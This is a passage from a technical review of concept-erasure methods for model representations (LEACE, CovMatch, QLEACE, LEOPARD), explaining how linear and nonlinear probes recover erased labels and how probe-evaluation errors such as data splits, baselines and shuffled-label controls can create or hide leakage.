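CovMatch also deletes any leftover difference in means, which LEACE has already reduced to almost nothing. It applies the same edit to every input, so it cannot add label information. Despite its name, it does not make the covariances match. With a binary label, each class covariance differs from the average covariance by a multiple of $\Delta\Sigma$, so CovMatch deletes the same two directions as two rounds of ALF-QLEACE and has the same weaknesses.

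The table gives averages over the thirteen models.

| Erased label | Majority baseline (%) | MLP after LEACE (%) | Leakage (points) | MLP after LEACE and CovMatch (%) | Leakage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.9 | 74.3 | +20.4 | 68.7 | +14.8 |
| Safety | 51.0 | 73.2 | +22.2 | 62.5 | +11.5 |
| Sycophancy | 56.0 | 69.3 | +13.3 | 56.3 | +0.3 |

CovMatch removed nearly all the leakage in some settings and little in others, depending on the label and the model. It brought leakage to within half a point of zero in twelve settings for sycophancy, four for safety and none for gender. In Mistral 7B, it reduced the probe's accuracy on sycophancy from 92.0% to the baseline of 55.1%, but accuracy on gender fell only from 85.1% to 81.5%, and on safety from 82.5% to 81.1%. Accuracy on profession, the control concept, usually fell only slightly. It was 1.6 points lower on average than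 before any erasure, though 8.7 points lower in one Gemma model.

The paper's main comparison averages only over settings in which control accuracy stays within a budget. With a one-point budget, leakage averages 18.3 over 38 settings for LEACE and 9.6 over only 30 settings for LEACE with CovMatch, so the two averages do not cover the same settings. With a ten-point budget, both averages cover all 39 settings, and leakage is 18.6 for LEACE and 8.9 with CovMatch. The difference in coverage therefore does not explain why leakage halved.

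Some of the individual accuracies raise doubts about the probe. For gender in Gemma-3-12B, its accuracy was exactly the baseline after LEACE but 60.6% after CovMatch. Deleting directions cannot create label information, so the probe must have missed information that remained after LEACE. For sycophancy, accuracy after CovMatch equals the baseline to the last digit in twelve of thirteen models. Those probes almost certainly predicted the same label for every input, which happens when there is nothing to learn or when training stops too early.

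Avitan and colleagues also ran the erasers on CelebA, a set of face photographs with forty yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling" or "wearing a hat". The representations were 768-dimensional vectors from the image encoder CLIP. Mean leakage was 6.4 points after LEACE and 5.1 after CovMatch. It fell from 4.7 points to zero for bangs and from 9.7 to 3.0 for arched eyebrows, but rose from 37.3 to 37.7 for "male" and fell only from 40.0 to 38.0 for lipstick. With 1,200 training images per attribute, the estimated eigenvectors are noisy, so these results are weaker evidence about the covariances than the ones from language models.

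### The manifold-constrained loop

To remove the rest, Avitan and colleagues nudged each vector repeatedly in directions that make a probe less able to read the label. They assume that natural representations lie near a curved surface of much lower dimension than the full space, a *manifold*, and that an edit damages other information less if it stays on that surface. One round of the loop works as follows:

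1. Take an MLP with 512 hidden units, trained to predict the label from the current vectors. Train a new one every eight rounds.
2. For each vector, compute the direction in which a small change would alter the MLP's prediction most.
3. Find the vector's nearest neighbours among the unedited representations, and use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which they vary.
4. Keep only the part of the prediction-changing direction that lies within those main directions, giving more weight to the ones with more variation.
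5. Reduce the vector's component along the result, moving it by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

After LEACE, CovMatch and up to sixty rounds of the loop, mean leakage was 0.0 points in the 38 settings that stayed within a five-point budget. Without the restriction to the neighbours' directions, the same procedure left about ten points of leakage and kept only 32 settings within that budget. The full procedure took about eight minutes for one setting, compared with seven seconds for LEACE and CovMatch.

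The figure of 0.0 is somewhat optimistic because, for each setting, the researchers chose the round whose leakage was closest to zero on the same test examples they used to report the result.

The loop's success also doesn't show which moments held the remaining signal, because the loop follows the gradient of an MLP, which uses any difference that helps it separate the classes. With LEACE but no CovMatch, the loop still reduced leakage to 0.6 points, so it must have removed the signal that CovMatch would have removed. Even with neither step beforehand, when the class means still differed, the loop reduced leakage to 1.6 points.

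### Covariance differences that CovMatch leaves behind

In the earlier example, 500 independent Gaussian coordinates each have 10% more variance in one class than in the other. CovMatch would delete two of them, and the best rule on the other 498 would still be right 77% of the time. These classes differ only in covariance, yet the leakage would be 27 points, nearly twice what remained for gender.

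Avitan and colleagues anticipate this objection, writing that for a binary label the top two eigenvectors capture the difference in variance and the later ones describe noise. But a binary label limits only the difference in means to a single direction, so the covariances can differ in any number of directions.

They also report that deleting three or more eigenvectors did not reduce leakage further and began to lower control accuracy. The table they cite can't support this claim, because all the erasure methods it compares use at most two eigenvectors. Even if the claim is correct, it would not rule out a signal spread thinly over many directions, since deleting those directions one at a time would look the same as if there were no signal. In the example with 500 coordinates, deleting a third direction lowers accuracy by about 0.02 percentage points, which no experiment of this size could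 detect.

CovMatch may also have chosen the wrong two directions because, like ALF-QLEACE, it ranks directions by the difference between the class variances rather than their ratio. This matters when some directions vary much more than others. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) describes the covariance within each class as far from spherical in models of about seven billion parameters.

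One could correct for this by rescaling the space so that the average of the two class covariances is the identity matrix. A direction with variance ratio $r$ then has eigenvalue $2(r-1)/(r+1)$. Variances of 11 and 10 give 0.10, while variances of 0.04 and 0.01 give 1.2, so the second pair correctly ranks first. But rescaling also magnifies noise in directions that hardly vary. When Lee and colleagues rescaled their vectors in a similar way before fitting a logistic regression, its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790.

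One can't safely attribute the 9.7 points that CovMatch removed to covariances either, because deleting a direction removes everything along it, including any difference in higher moments. On sycophancy, LEACE left 37 points of leakage in Mistral 7B and 30 and 35 points in the two Llama models. CovMatch removed all of it, but INLP, which doesn't use covariances, left only 0.3 points in each model. One can conclude only that the signal lay in directions that both methods deleted.

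Some of the 14.8 points left for gender may come from covariances, and CovMatch may have removed some higher-moment signal along with the two directions. The 14.8 points are therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the higher-moment signal.

### How a correlated concept creates both kinds of signal

We should expect the covariances of women's and men's biography representations to differ along many directions. Biographies from one profession tend to have similar representations, and women and men work in each profession in different proportions, so each gender is a different mixture of the same profession clusters.

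Suppose that the 28 clusters all have the same shape and that, after LEACE, cluster $k$ has its centre at $m_k$, measured from the overall mean. Let $c_k$ be the share of women who work in profession $k$ minus the share of men who do. The difference between the class means is $\sum_k c_k m_k$, which LEACE has made zero. The shape of the clusters cancels from the difference between the class covariances, leaving

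$$\Delta\Sigma = \sum_{k=1}^{28} c_k\,m_k m_k^\top .$$

Before erasure, 28 centres in general position span 27 dimensions, and LEACE removes one of them. If no $c_k$ is zero, $\Delta\Sigma$ has rank 26, the highest possible.

To prove this, suppose $\Delta\Sigma\,v = 0$ for some direction $v$, so that $\sum_k c_k(m_k^\top v)\,m_k = 0$. The weights $c_k(m_k^\top v)$ also sum to zero, because $\sum_k c_k m_k = 0$. But centres that have lost only one dimension satisfy only one such relation up to scale, with weights $c_k$. The products $m_k^\top v$ must therefore all be equal, so the centres do not differ along $v$.

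CovMatch would reduce the rank of this difference from 26 to 24. Real clusters vary in shape and overlap, so the true rank will differ, but nothing suggests it would be as low as two.

The same mixture produces differences in higher moments. With three professions instead of 28, the centres lie on a line after LEACE, and they might look like this:

| Position of the centre | Share of women | Share of men |
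|---|---|---|
| −1 | 60% | 30% |
| 0 | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% |

Both means are zero, but the second and third moments differ. The variance between the centres is 2.4 for women and 1.2 for men, and the average cube is 4.8 for women and 2.4 for men. If the clusters are tight and the genders equally common, the best rule guesses "man" at 0 and "woman" elsewhere, and it is right 70% of the time. For two Gaussian classes with these variances, the best rule would be right only 58% of the time. The variances alone account for 8 of the 20 points above chance, but CovMatch would remove all 20 because it would delete the whole line.

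A probe that exploits this mixture predicts gender by recognising the profession, so an eraser that keeps professions easy to tell apart will usually keep some of the gender signal too. This makes one of Avitan and colleagues' results puzzling. After the full procedure, the gender probe was at its baseline, but profession accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than in the unedited vectors. One could test for remaining signal by predicting each person's profession from the edited vectors, then guessing whichever gender is more common among training examples with that predicted profession. The paper does not report such a check.

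So far, the representation has encoded gender only through profession. If it also encodes the label directly, mean matching can move the signal into the third moments. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives the algebra and an example with 19,237 chest X-rays. The label to erase is whether the patient has a chest tube, and the task is to detect a collapsed lung. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

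Take any weighted sum of the coordinates whose average is higher by $d$ when the lung has collapsed, with or without a tube. Because of the different shares, this gap alone would make the average $0.88d - 0.11d = 0.77d$ higher for images with a tube. Mean-matching erasure makes the two averages equal, so among patients with the same diagnosis, the images with a tube must score $0.77d$ lower. Setting $d=1$ and measuring from the healthy lungs without a tube, the four groups have these averages:

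| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy lung | −0.77 | 0 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.23 | 1 |

Along the line, the groups alternate between tube and no tube. If each group were tightly packed around its average, a cubic probe could separate tube from no tube perfectly. The variances barely differ, at 0.105 with a tube and 0.097 without. The third central moments, which are the averages of the cubed deviation from the mean, are −0.080 with a tube and +0.076 without. In this idealised case, nearly all the signal along the line is in moments higher than the covariances.

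The biographies probably contain both kinds of signal, because their vectors surely encode gender directly, through pronouns and first names, as well as through profession. The mixture explanation predicts both kinds but not their proportions.

### Comparing a quadratic probe with an MLP

No probe beats the best quadratic rule when the classes are Gaussian. If an MLP clearly outperforms a well-trained quadratic probe on the same erased vectors, it must therefore be using information beyond means and covariances.

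The quadratic probe is difficult to train well. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes an attempt to predict from the representations of small language models whether a word is singular or plural. With 512 dimensions, a full quadratic probe took 44 minutes to train, and with 768 or more it exceeded the computing budget. At 5,120 dimensions, it would need over 13 million input features.

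The paper also tries versions that take less compute, but these could miss the signal. One uses the squares of the coordinates but not their products, so it cannot detect a difference in correlation. Another first reduces the vectors to their 16, 32 or 64 directions of highest variance, which may not be the directions where the variance ratio is large.

An SVM with the kernel $(1+x^\top x')^2$ can fit the same quadratic scores without computing the long list of features. For 7,200 training examples, it needs only a 7,200 by 7,200 table of kernel values, whatever the dimension. It can still overfit, so regularisation matters. Regularisation helped even a linear probe, raising the AUROC of Lee and colleagues' logistic regression from 0.928 to 0.952. A gap of a few points between a quadratic probe and an MLP could just as easily come from how each was tuned.

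A tie between the quadratic probe and the MLP would also be hard to interpret. In the example with three professions, a quadratic score can give each of the three positions exactly the right odds, so both probes reach 70%. But if the classes were Gaussian with the same variances as in the example, no probe could exceed 58%. The comparison therefore shows whether a quadratic boundary is enough to read the label, but not whether the covariances alone contain the signal.

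Shao and colleagues trained both quadratic and Gaussian-kernel SVMs on GloVe vectors, which comes close to this test, but they did not list the accuracies, so the two SVMs cannot be compared precisely. Avitan and colleagues used no quadratic probe, so their 39 settings do not provide this comparison for language models.

### Replacing the representations with Gaussian samples

To test whether covariances alone can explain the leakage, one can estimate the mean and covariance of each class's erased vectors, draw new vectors from a Gaussian with that mean and covariance, and train the same MLP on them. If leakage on fresh Gaussian samples is close to leakage on the real vectors, covariances can explain it without higher moments. If it is near zero, the probe trained on the real vectors must have used higher moments.

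Belrose and colleagues built samples of this kind for images in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They chose Gaussians because these have the highest possible entropy and so add the least structure. They also made versions that keep pixel values in the permitted range, and some that match third moments too. Samples that match only the first two moments are clearly recognisable for handwritten digits, but for CIFAR-10 they look nothing like the animals and vehicles they represent.

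Their analysis also shows how a probe's output depends on each moment. They expand a network's loss around the mean input, and the same expansion works for a probe's score $s$. If the class means are equal and $s$ is smooth enough,

$$\mathbb{E}_A[s(X)]-\mathbb{E}_B[s(X)] = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H\,(\Sigma_A-\Sigma_B)\big) + \text{terms from third and higher moments},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $s$ at the common mean. The first term is the contribution of the covariances. For a ReLU network, however, $H$ is zero almost everywhere, because the score is made of flat pieces. One therefore has to measure the contribution with samples instead of reading it off the formula.

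Belrose and colleagues trained their networks on real images and tested them on synthetic Gaussian ones. Accuracy on the Gaussian images rose early in training and later declined, often to below chance, because the networks had come to rely on features that these images lacked. A fully trained probe could likewise fail on Gaussian versions of the erased vectors even when the covariances hold plenty of label information, so the test needs a new probe trained on those Gaussian versions.

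A test that uses Gaussian samples also needs good covariance estimates. The largest model in Avitan and colleagues' study has 5,376 dimensions but only about 3,600 training examples per class. Gaussian samples drawn from such an estimate lie in a subspace that differs between the classes by chance, and a probe could learn to recognise these subspaces. One precaution is to draw the training samples from covariances estimated on half of the data and the test samples from covariances estimated on the other half. Another is to repeat the test with shuffled labels, which shows how much leakage comes from estimation error alone.

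Belrose and colleagues did not apply the method to erased representations, and none of the erasure studies described so far uses it. Real representations are not exactly Gaussian. Lee and colleagues compared vectors for factual and hallucinated text in three models and three datasets, and a normality test rejected a Gaussian shape for both classes in all nine model-dataset combinations. These departures may not carry label information, since both classes could depart from a Gaussian in the same way. The study's main result, that detection falls to chance once the difference in means is gone, doesn't settle the question because it comes from logistic regression, a linear method that has almost no signal to use once the means match.

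### Matching the full covariances

The remaining approach is to equalise the class covariances completely with QLEACE and then train a new MLP. If leakage disappears, the covariances accounted for the signal the probe had found. If leakage remains, it could come from higher moments or from backfiring, in which QLEACE itself can add label information because it uses each input's true label.

There are two ways to rule out backfiring. One is to choose each vector's map with a classifier whose only input is that vector, so the edit can't add label information. How closely the covariances match then depends on how accurate the classifier is. The other is to use no labels when editing, and to keep deleting directions with large variance ratios until a probe trained on Gaussian samples can no longer predict the label. Deleting many directions also weakens a probe for unrelated reasons, so this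 method needs a control that deletes the same number of random directions.

In Quirke and Belrose's image experiments, whether the signal lay in covariances or higher moments depended on the network. Their MLP hardly learned the CIFAR-10 classes after QLEACE, so it must have relied almost entirely on means and covariances. After the gradient-based edit, which did not backfire, ConvNeXt still learned nearly as well as before, so it could use higher moments instead.

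An MLP probe with 128 hidden units and at most 200 training steps is much more like the first of these networks. If language models' representations behave like images in this respect, a good part of the 14.8 points for gender comes from covariance differences that CovMatch did not remove. This is an argument by analogy, and a direct test could easily overturn it.

For language models, Singh and colleagues have come closest to a direct test with MiMiC, which matches the full covariances. They used a classifier's predictions instead of true labels, which guards against backfiring, and first reduced the Llama vectors to 768 dimensions, which makes the covariances easier to estimate. But they did not report how well a newly trained MLP could predict gender from the edited vectors, which would distinguish between the two explanations. There is plenty of data to measure this, since the dataset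 has almost 400,000 biographies, of which Avitan and colleagues trained on 7,200.

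## Measurement errors that create or hide a recovered signal

Asking which moments hold a leftover signal only makes sense if the measured leakage is real. Studies of erased representations often train a probe on a few thousand vectors with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. At that size, sampling error, an undertrained probe or a careless data split can raise or lower the measured leakage by several points.

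### The eraser's fitting sample

LEACE equalises the class means only on the vectors used to fit it. A linear probe trained on those same vectors learns to make the same guess for every input, so it also scores at the baseline on new data. A probe trained on other vectors from the same source can learn the slight difference between their class means. Training the probe on the fitting sample therefore hides information that remains in new inputs.

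*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* tested linear erasure on Llama-2-7b-chat, using pairs of short scenarios labelled by which one is more pleasant. The researchers split about 13,700 training examples in half, fitted the erasers on one half and trained a linear classifier on the other. The classifier scored above 50% after LEACE, and also after deletion of the difference between the class means. When they trained it on the same half used to fit the erasers, it scored about 50%.

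One study used a classifier's accuracy on its training data as an upper limit on the remaining information and its accuracy on about 4,800 test examples as a lower limit. Only the test accuracy is informative, because the model's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, and a linear classifier in that many dimensions can almost always separate 6,850 points perfectly, even if their labels are random.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* estimates how large the leftover difference is. Rescale the space so that the covariance within each class is roughly the identity matrix. The estimated difference between the class means then has a small random error in each of the $d$ dimensions. LEACE deletes the estimated direction, and most of the error stays behind. If the original signal was strong, the squared length of the true difference that remains is about

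$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)},$$

where $n$ is the number of fitting examples and $p$ is the share of one class. For 768 dimensions and 7,200 examples of a balanced label, this is 0.43. If the classes are Gaussian with equal covariances, a linear probe that knew the direction of this difference would be right 63% of the time. One that had to estimate it from another 7,200 examples would be right about 59% of the time. A quadratic or MLP probe could use the same difference, and its success would then look like nonlinear recovery.

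Training a linear probe on the same split shows how much of the leakage sampling error can explain. On the CelebA faces, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the eraser's fitting data and 0.538 to 0.554 on new people. With about 93,000 fitting images per run, the formula gives a rough ceiling of 0.55 for a balanced label, so sampling error can account for the linear probe's result but not for the MLP's AUROC of 0.863 to 0.903.

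Training the probe on the sample used to fit the eraser also hides covariance differences. After QLEACE, a quadratic probe trained on that sample cannot reach a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess, however much the class covariances differ on new data.

Fitting the eraser on all the data before splitting them causes a different error. The eraser makes the class means equal over the whole dataset, so any difference between them in the training part comes with an opposite difference in the test part. If 80% of the data are in the training part and both parts have the same class proportions, a training difference of 0.01 along some axis implies a test difference of −0.04. A linear probe that learns the training difference is therefore systematically wrong on the test data.

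*PRISM* (2026) derives the size of this effect for a related step, subtracting each class's own mean before cross-validation. Let there be $n$ examples per class, with $t$ of them in each test fold, and let the probe assign each point to the nearer class average. If the classes have the same Gaussian distribution, then

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\Big(1-\frac tn\Big)\sqrt{\frac{2d_{\text{eff}}}{2+(2t-1)(1-t/n)}}\right),$$

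where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $d_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of directions that share the variance. With 1,000 examples per class, five folds and $d_{\text{eff}}=100$, the expected AUROC is 0.26. Real leakage could be present and still come out as 0.5.

Fitting an eraser on the same data as one of two probes can also produce a false difference between the probes. *PRISM* tested whether a model's compliant answers carried a signal beyond which prompt it had seen, using the model's refusals as a control. In simulations without such a signal, *PRISM* fitted an eraser on the same refusals that trained the control probe. This lowered the control probe's score but not the other probe's, creating a false difference in every run. Fitting the eraser on half of the training queries and both probes on the other half reduced false alarms to 10–40% of runs. That rate was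 still too high to rely on the raw difference, so *PRISM* based its decisions on confidence intervals.

### Too many features for the data

A full quadratic probe on 768 dimensions has 295,296 second-order features, so with only 7,200 training examples it can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. This overfitting lowers accuracy on separate test data rather than inflating it, because most of the fitted weights are noise.

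A failed quadratic probe is very weak evidence that the class covariances are equal, because the probe may have had too few training examples. In the earlier example of 500 Gaussian coordinates with slightly unequal variances, the best rule is right 77% of the time. A probe that scales all squares and products to the same variance, then weights each by the difference between its class averages, would be right only about 55% of the time after training on 7,200 examples. It would need roughly 210,000 to reach 70%. A probe restricted to the 500 squares would reach 76% with the original 7,200, but only because the classes in this example don't differ in their correlations.

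Regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, limits the noise but can also suppress the signal, as it probably did for some of the kernel SVMs applied to GloVe vectors. Researchers have to choose the strength of the penalty using validation data, with a separate search for each type of probe.

Two further checks help distinguish a weak probe from an absent signal. The first is to train the probe on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and more examples. If accuracy is still rising at the largest size, the probe has not reached its limit. The second is to plant a signal, for example by stretching one class by a known amount along many directions, and see whether the probe finds it. *PRISM*'s split-sample test detected a planted signal in only 30–70% of runs, so a negative result from it would have been weak evidence that the signal was absent.

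Overfitting inflates recovery when training and test data overlap. *PRISM* reports that 194 of the 685 positive test examples for another group's published probe also appeared word for word in its training data. Overlap does not explain that probe's result, however, because a simple word-count classifier did as well even without the duplicates. Several texts by one person, or several answers to one question, can have a similar effect when they are divided between training and test data, because a probe may recognise the person or the question. All the texts from one person or question therefore have to go on the same side of the split.

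Mismatched files can also hide a signal. When the same researchers paired hidden states from one run of a model with labels from another, their probe scored 0.425 and its control 0.594, which could be mistaken for a negative result. With matching files, the probe scored 0.69 and the control 0.81.

### Baselines and sampling error

With $m$ test examples, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/m}$. This is 1.02 percentage points for the 2,400 test examples in each of Avitan and colleagues' settings, so leakage of one or two points in a single setting could easily be chance. The standard error covers only the choice of test examples, and a different training sample or random seed would add more variation.

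Repeating cross-validation with new random splits reuses the same examples, so the results are not independent. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that treating five such repetitions as independent gave false-positive rates of 22–37% at a nominal rate of 5%. Testing on new examples is a better check. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026), a linear probe for whether an answer was correct had a cross-validated AUROC of 0.683 on 100 examples but fell to chance on 193 new prompts. The share of correct answers also fell, from 58% to 28.5%, so the new prompts may have differed in other ways.

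Unbalanced classes can hide leakage when it is measured by accuracy. Only 7.4% of the chest X-rays in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* show a chest tube, so always guessing "no tube" is right 92.6% of the time. Suppose a probe could identify a group of images in which 40% show a tube. That would be serious leakage, but the best guess for every image in the group would still be "no tube", so accuracy would stay at 92.6%. AUROC, cross-entropy or a balanced test set would reveal the leakage.

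The majority baseline must be calculated from the test data. A probe that always predicted the more common class among the 100 examples above would be right on 28.5% of the new prompts. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) mentions an extreme case. If the classes are exactly balanced and each example is tested after training on all the others, the held-out example always belongs to the rarer class in the training data, so a majority guesser scores 0%.

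If a probe for a balanced binary label reliably scores below 50% on new data, its predictions contain information about the label, since swapping them would turn, for example, 43% accuracy into 57%. This reasoning fails when the low score comes from how the data were split.

A probe should test for the same label that the eraser removed, because removing a score's correlation with a continuous measure can leave information about a yes-or-no label derived from that measure. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) adjusted a score so that it no longer correlated with a continuous measure of surface cues, then used the adjusted score to predict whether that measure exceeded a threshold. The AUROC was 0.451, 0.559 and 0.648 on three datasets.

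Reporting the best of many probes inflates measured recovery. If ten independent probes with no information are each tested on 2,400 examples, the best will score about 1.6 points above the baseline on average. Real probes tend to make similar errors, so the excess is usually smaller. *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (2009) proves that when there is no signal, the lowest cross-validation error among several settings is too optimistic on average. The remedy is to choose the probe on validation data and run only that one on the test data.

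Probe selection can also hide a recoverable signal. In the X-ray study, the validation data had too few images of healthy lungs with a tube for the researchers to choose a probe by its performance within each diagnosis, so they used a fallback rule that sometimes picked a linear probe instead of an MLP. For two of the three image encoders, the selected probes had AUROCs of 0.671 and 0.648 within diagnoses, while the MLP alone reached 0.723 and 0.731.

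### What a probe at chance shows

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed early on that a probe can fail on a representation that still holds the label. They trained a small recurrent network to predict the sentiment of tweets and a second network, the adversary, to predict the writer's race from the first network's representation. Training penalized the first network whenever the adversary did well. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, on data where guessing gives 50%.

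They then froze the representation and trained a new network with the same architecture as the adversary. It predicted race with 56.0% accuracy on the same data and 59.7% on 166,000 new tweets. Without adversarial training, accuracy was 64.5%, so the procedure removed some of the information, but much less than one would infer from the adversary's score. Race, gender and age also remained predictable in three other experiments, with accuracies between 57.3% and 63.1%.

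Elazar and Goldberg found that new networks could recover the labels even from the encoder's training examples, so the recovery was not just due to the encoder failing to generalise. More likely, the encoder only had to make the adversary fail with its current weights, and those kept changing. Using five adversaries at once reduced the accuracy of a network trained afterwards from 56.0% to 54.8%. Enlarging a single adversary didn't help in this experiment.

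The same lesson applies to testing any eraser, including LEACE, which does not train against an adversary. A score at chance shows only that one probe, with its particular architecture, data, penalty and training time, did not find the label. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), an MLP scored 0.517 on one layer of a small transformer, while a linear probe scored 0.572. An MLP can approximate any linear rule arbitrarily well, so its lower score must come from training. Undertraining may also explain why Avitan and colleagues' probe missed information.

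### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels breaks their connection to the representations, so a probe trained on shuffled labels should score at the baseline on correctly labelled test data. If it scores higher on average, something in the procedure is leaking labels. In *Refit the Probe*, ten shuffles gave average accuracies between 0.498 and 0.502 for a label with a baseline of 0.5.

The spread of these scores shows how much a result can vary by chance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* used it to set a margin before testing for leakage. To count as leakage, the AUROC within task classes had to exceed 0.523 for the faces and 0.578 for the X-rays, which have far fewer positive examples.

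Shuffling the labels can't detect every error discussed here. If the labels are random from the start, the true class means are equal, and a label-free eraser such as LEACE leaves them equal. The shuffled-label control then scores at the baseline even if the real eraser leaves a difference in means on new data, so a linear probe is still needed to check for that difference.

Shuffling labels within groups isolates a narrower signal. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict success on a question from a model's hidden state. Success rates differ by position in the text, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the true labels outperformed those trained on the shuffled labels by an average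 of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other. For the biographies, one could shuffle gender within each profession. A probe trained on those labels could learn only which professions employ more women, so any advantage from the true labels would have to come from something else.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word type the same random label everywhere it appeared, and defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes had higher selectivity than MLPs with similar accuracy.

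This is a poor reason to prefer linear probes after erasure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a control is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced a trained language model with a random one, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Memorising labels helps in Hewitt and Liang's control because the same words recur in the test data. A probe can't score well by memorising labels if every test biography belongs to a new person.

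### Probes that read a correlated feature

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that a probe for one concept tends to use features of another. They prove that this can happen even when the first concept's features alone separate the classes perfectly.

Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest points. Suppose one coordinate encodes gender and another profession, and the points nearest the boundary have (gender, profession) coordinates $(1, 0.5)$ or $(-1, -0.5)$. A probe that uses only the gender coordinate is always right, with a margin of 1. Adding the profession coordinate at half the weight raises the margin to $1.25/\sqrt{1.25}\approx 1.12$. Maximising the margin therefore selects the mixed probe, although it is no more accurate. Points farther from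 the boundary need not show the same correlation.

INLP deletes the direction its probe uses. If that direction also encodes profession, deleting it damages profession information and leaves some gender information behind. Kumar and colleagues tested this with classifiers trained not to use the unwanted concept, so removing the concept should have changed nothing. On a dataset of sentence pairs, repeated INLP reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance at every nonzero correlation they tried between the concept and the task label.

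LEACE trains no probe, so the proof does not cover it, but LEACE also removes information about correlated concepts. In the X-ray study, using LEACE to erase the chest tube reduced a linear probe's AUROC for a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. With a version that erased the chest tube within each diagnosis, the AUROC was 0.865.

When a gender probe works by reading profession, its accuracy still shows that someone could infer gender from a shared vector, but it would be an error to conclude that the representation still encodes gender separately from profession.

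Testing within groups can distinguish these cases. Elazar and Goldberg trained some encoders on data in which sentiment and the protected label were correlated, but trained and tested their probes on balanced data, so that predicting sentiment would not help. In the X-ray study, the probe on LEACE's output detected the chest tube with an AUROC of 0.771 within diagnoses, which shows a signal separate from the diagnosis. The overall scores could hide this signal, because the probe reached only 0.804 while the diagnosis alone gives 0.886.

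Kumar and colleagues also object that Elazar and Goldberg count an attribute as a failure of removal even if the sentiment classifier never uses it. They propose a *spuriousness score* for use. It takes the examples that break the usual correlation and compares the classifier's accuracy on them with that of a classifier trained without the concept:

$$\psi = \left|\,1-\frac{\text{accuracy of the classifier}}{\text{accuracy of the clean classifier}}\,\right|.$$

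Accuracies of 60% and 80% give 0.25. This measure is better for someone who will deploy one fixed classifier. A probe is still needed if others will receive the vectors, because a low score for one classifier does not limit what a new one could learn.

### A testing protocol

1. Divide the data by person or source document into four parts, for fitting the eraser, training probes, validation and the final test. Before erasing anything, check that a probe can read the label from the unedited vectors, which would expose mismatched files.
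2. Train linear, quadratic, kernel and MLP probes from scratch on the second part. Tune each on the validation data, including its penalty and training time, and choose one nonlinear probe there. Run it and the linear probe once on the test data.
3. Report the majority baseline of the test data, a confidence interval and, for unbalanced labels, AUROC or cross-entropy.
4. Repeat the training with shuffled labels at least twenty times to find the range of scores that chance produces. If another label correlates with the erased one, repeat the test within its classes.
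5. Train the nonlinear probe on increasing amounts of data and on vectors with a planted covariance difference. If it finds no leakage, report the smallest planted difference that it could detect.
6. Count leakage as nonlinear only if the nonlinear probe exceeds both the shuffled-label range and the linear probe on the same split by more than sampling error.

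## Erasure methods aimed at nonlinear probes and what they cost

Three recent methods train an edit to give all classes the same distribution, which would prevent any probe from recovering the class. On BERT's vectors for biographies, they bring the accuracy of nonlinear gender probes to within a few points of the majority baseline, but profession accuracy falls from about 80% to between 54% and 74%.

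### Comparing whole distributions with a kernel

All three methods measure the remaining difference between classes with Gaussian kernels, written here as $\kappa(x,x')=\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares the average similarity within classes with the average similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(a,b),$$

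where $a, a'$ are independent draws from class A and $b, b'$ from class B. If one replaces the kernel with an ordinary inner product, this is the squared distance between the class means. With a Gaussian kernel it is zero only if the two distributions coincide.

HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, measures dependence between any two variables by adding up the squared covariances between their kernel features. The usual estimate from $n$ examples is

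$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH),$$

where $K$ and $L$ contain the kernel values for every pair of representations and every pair of labels, and $H$ subtracts averages. With characteristic kernels, such as the Gaussian, HSIC is zero only under independence. For a binary label, HSIC is just MMD² times a constant that depends on the class shares and the label kernel.

How well MMD detects a difference between classes depends heavily on the kernel's width. In the earlier example, class A is at $\pm1$ and class B is at 0 and $\pm2$, so the classes share no values, but their moments are equal up to the third. The squared MMD is 0.15 at $\sigma=1$. At $\sigma=10$ it is below $2\times10^{-8}$, which is too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

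### LEOPARD

Saillenfest and Lemberger proposed LEOPARD in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. It looks for an orthogonal projection $P=UU^\top$ after which the classes have the same distribution. The matrix $U$ has $r$ columns, and training minimises

$$\gamma\,\lVert U^\top U - I\rVert^2 + \mathrm{MMD}^2.$$

The first term keeps the columns close to perpendicular and of length one. After training, LEOPARD replaces $UU^\top$ with the nearest exact projection. It sums five Gaussian kernels, with widths from one eighth to twice the typical distance between vectors, to avoid depending on a single width.

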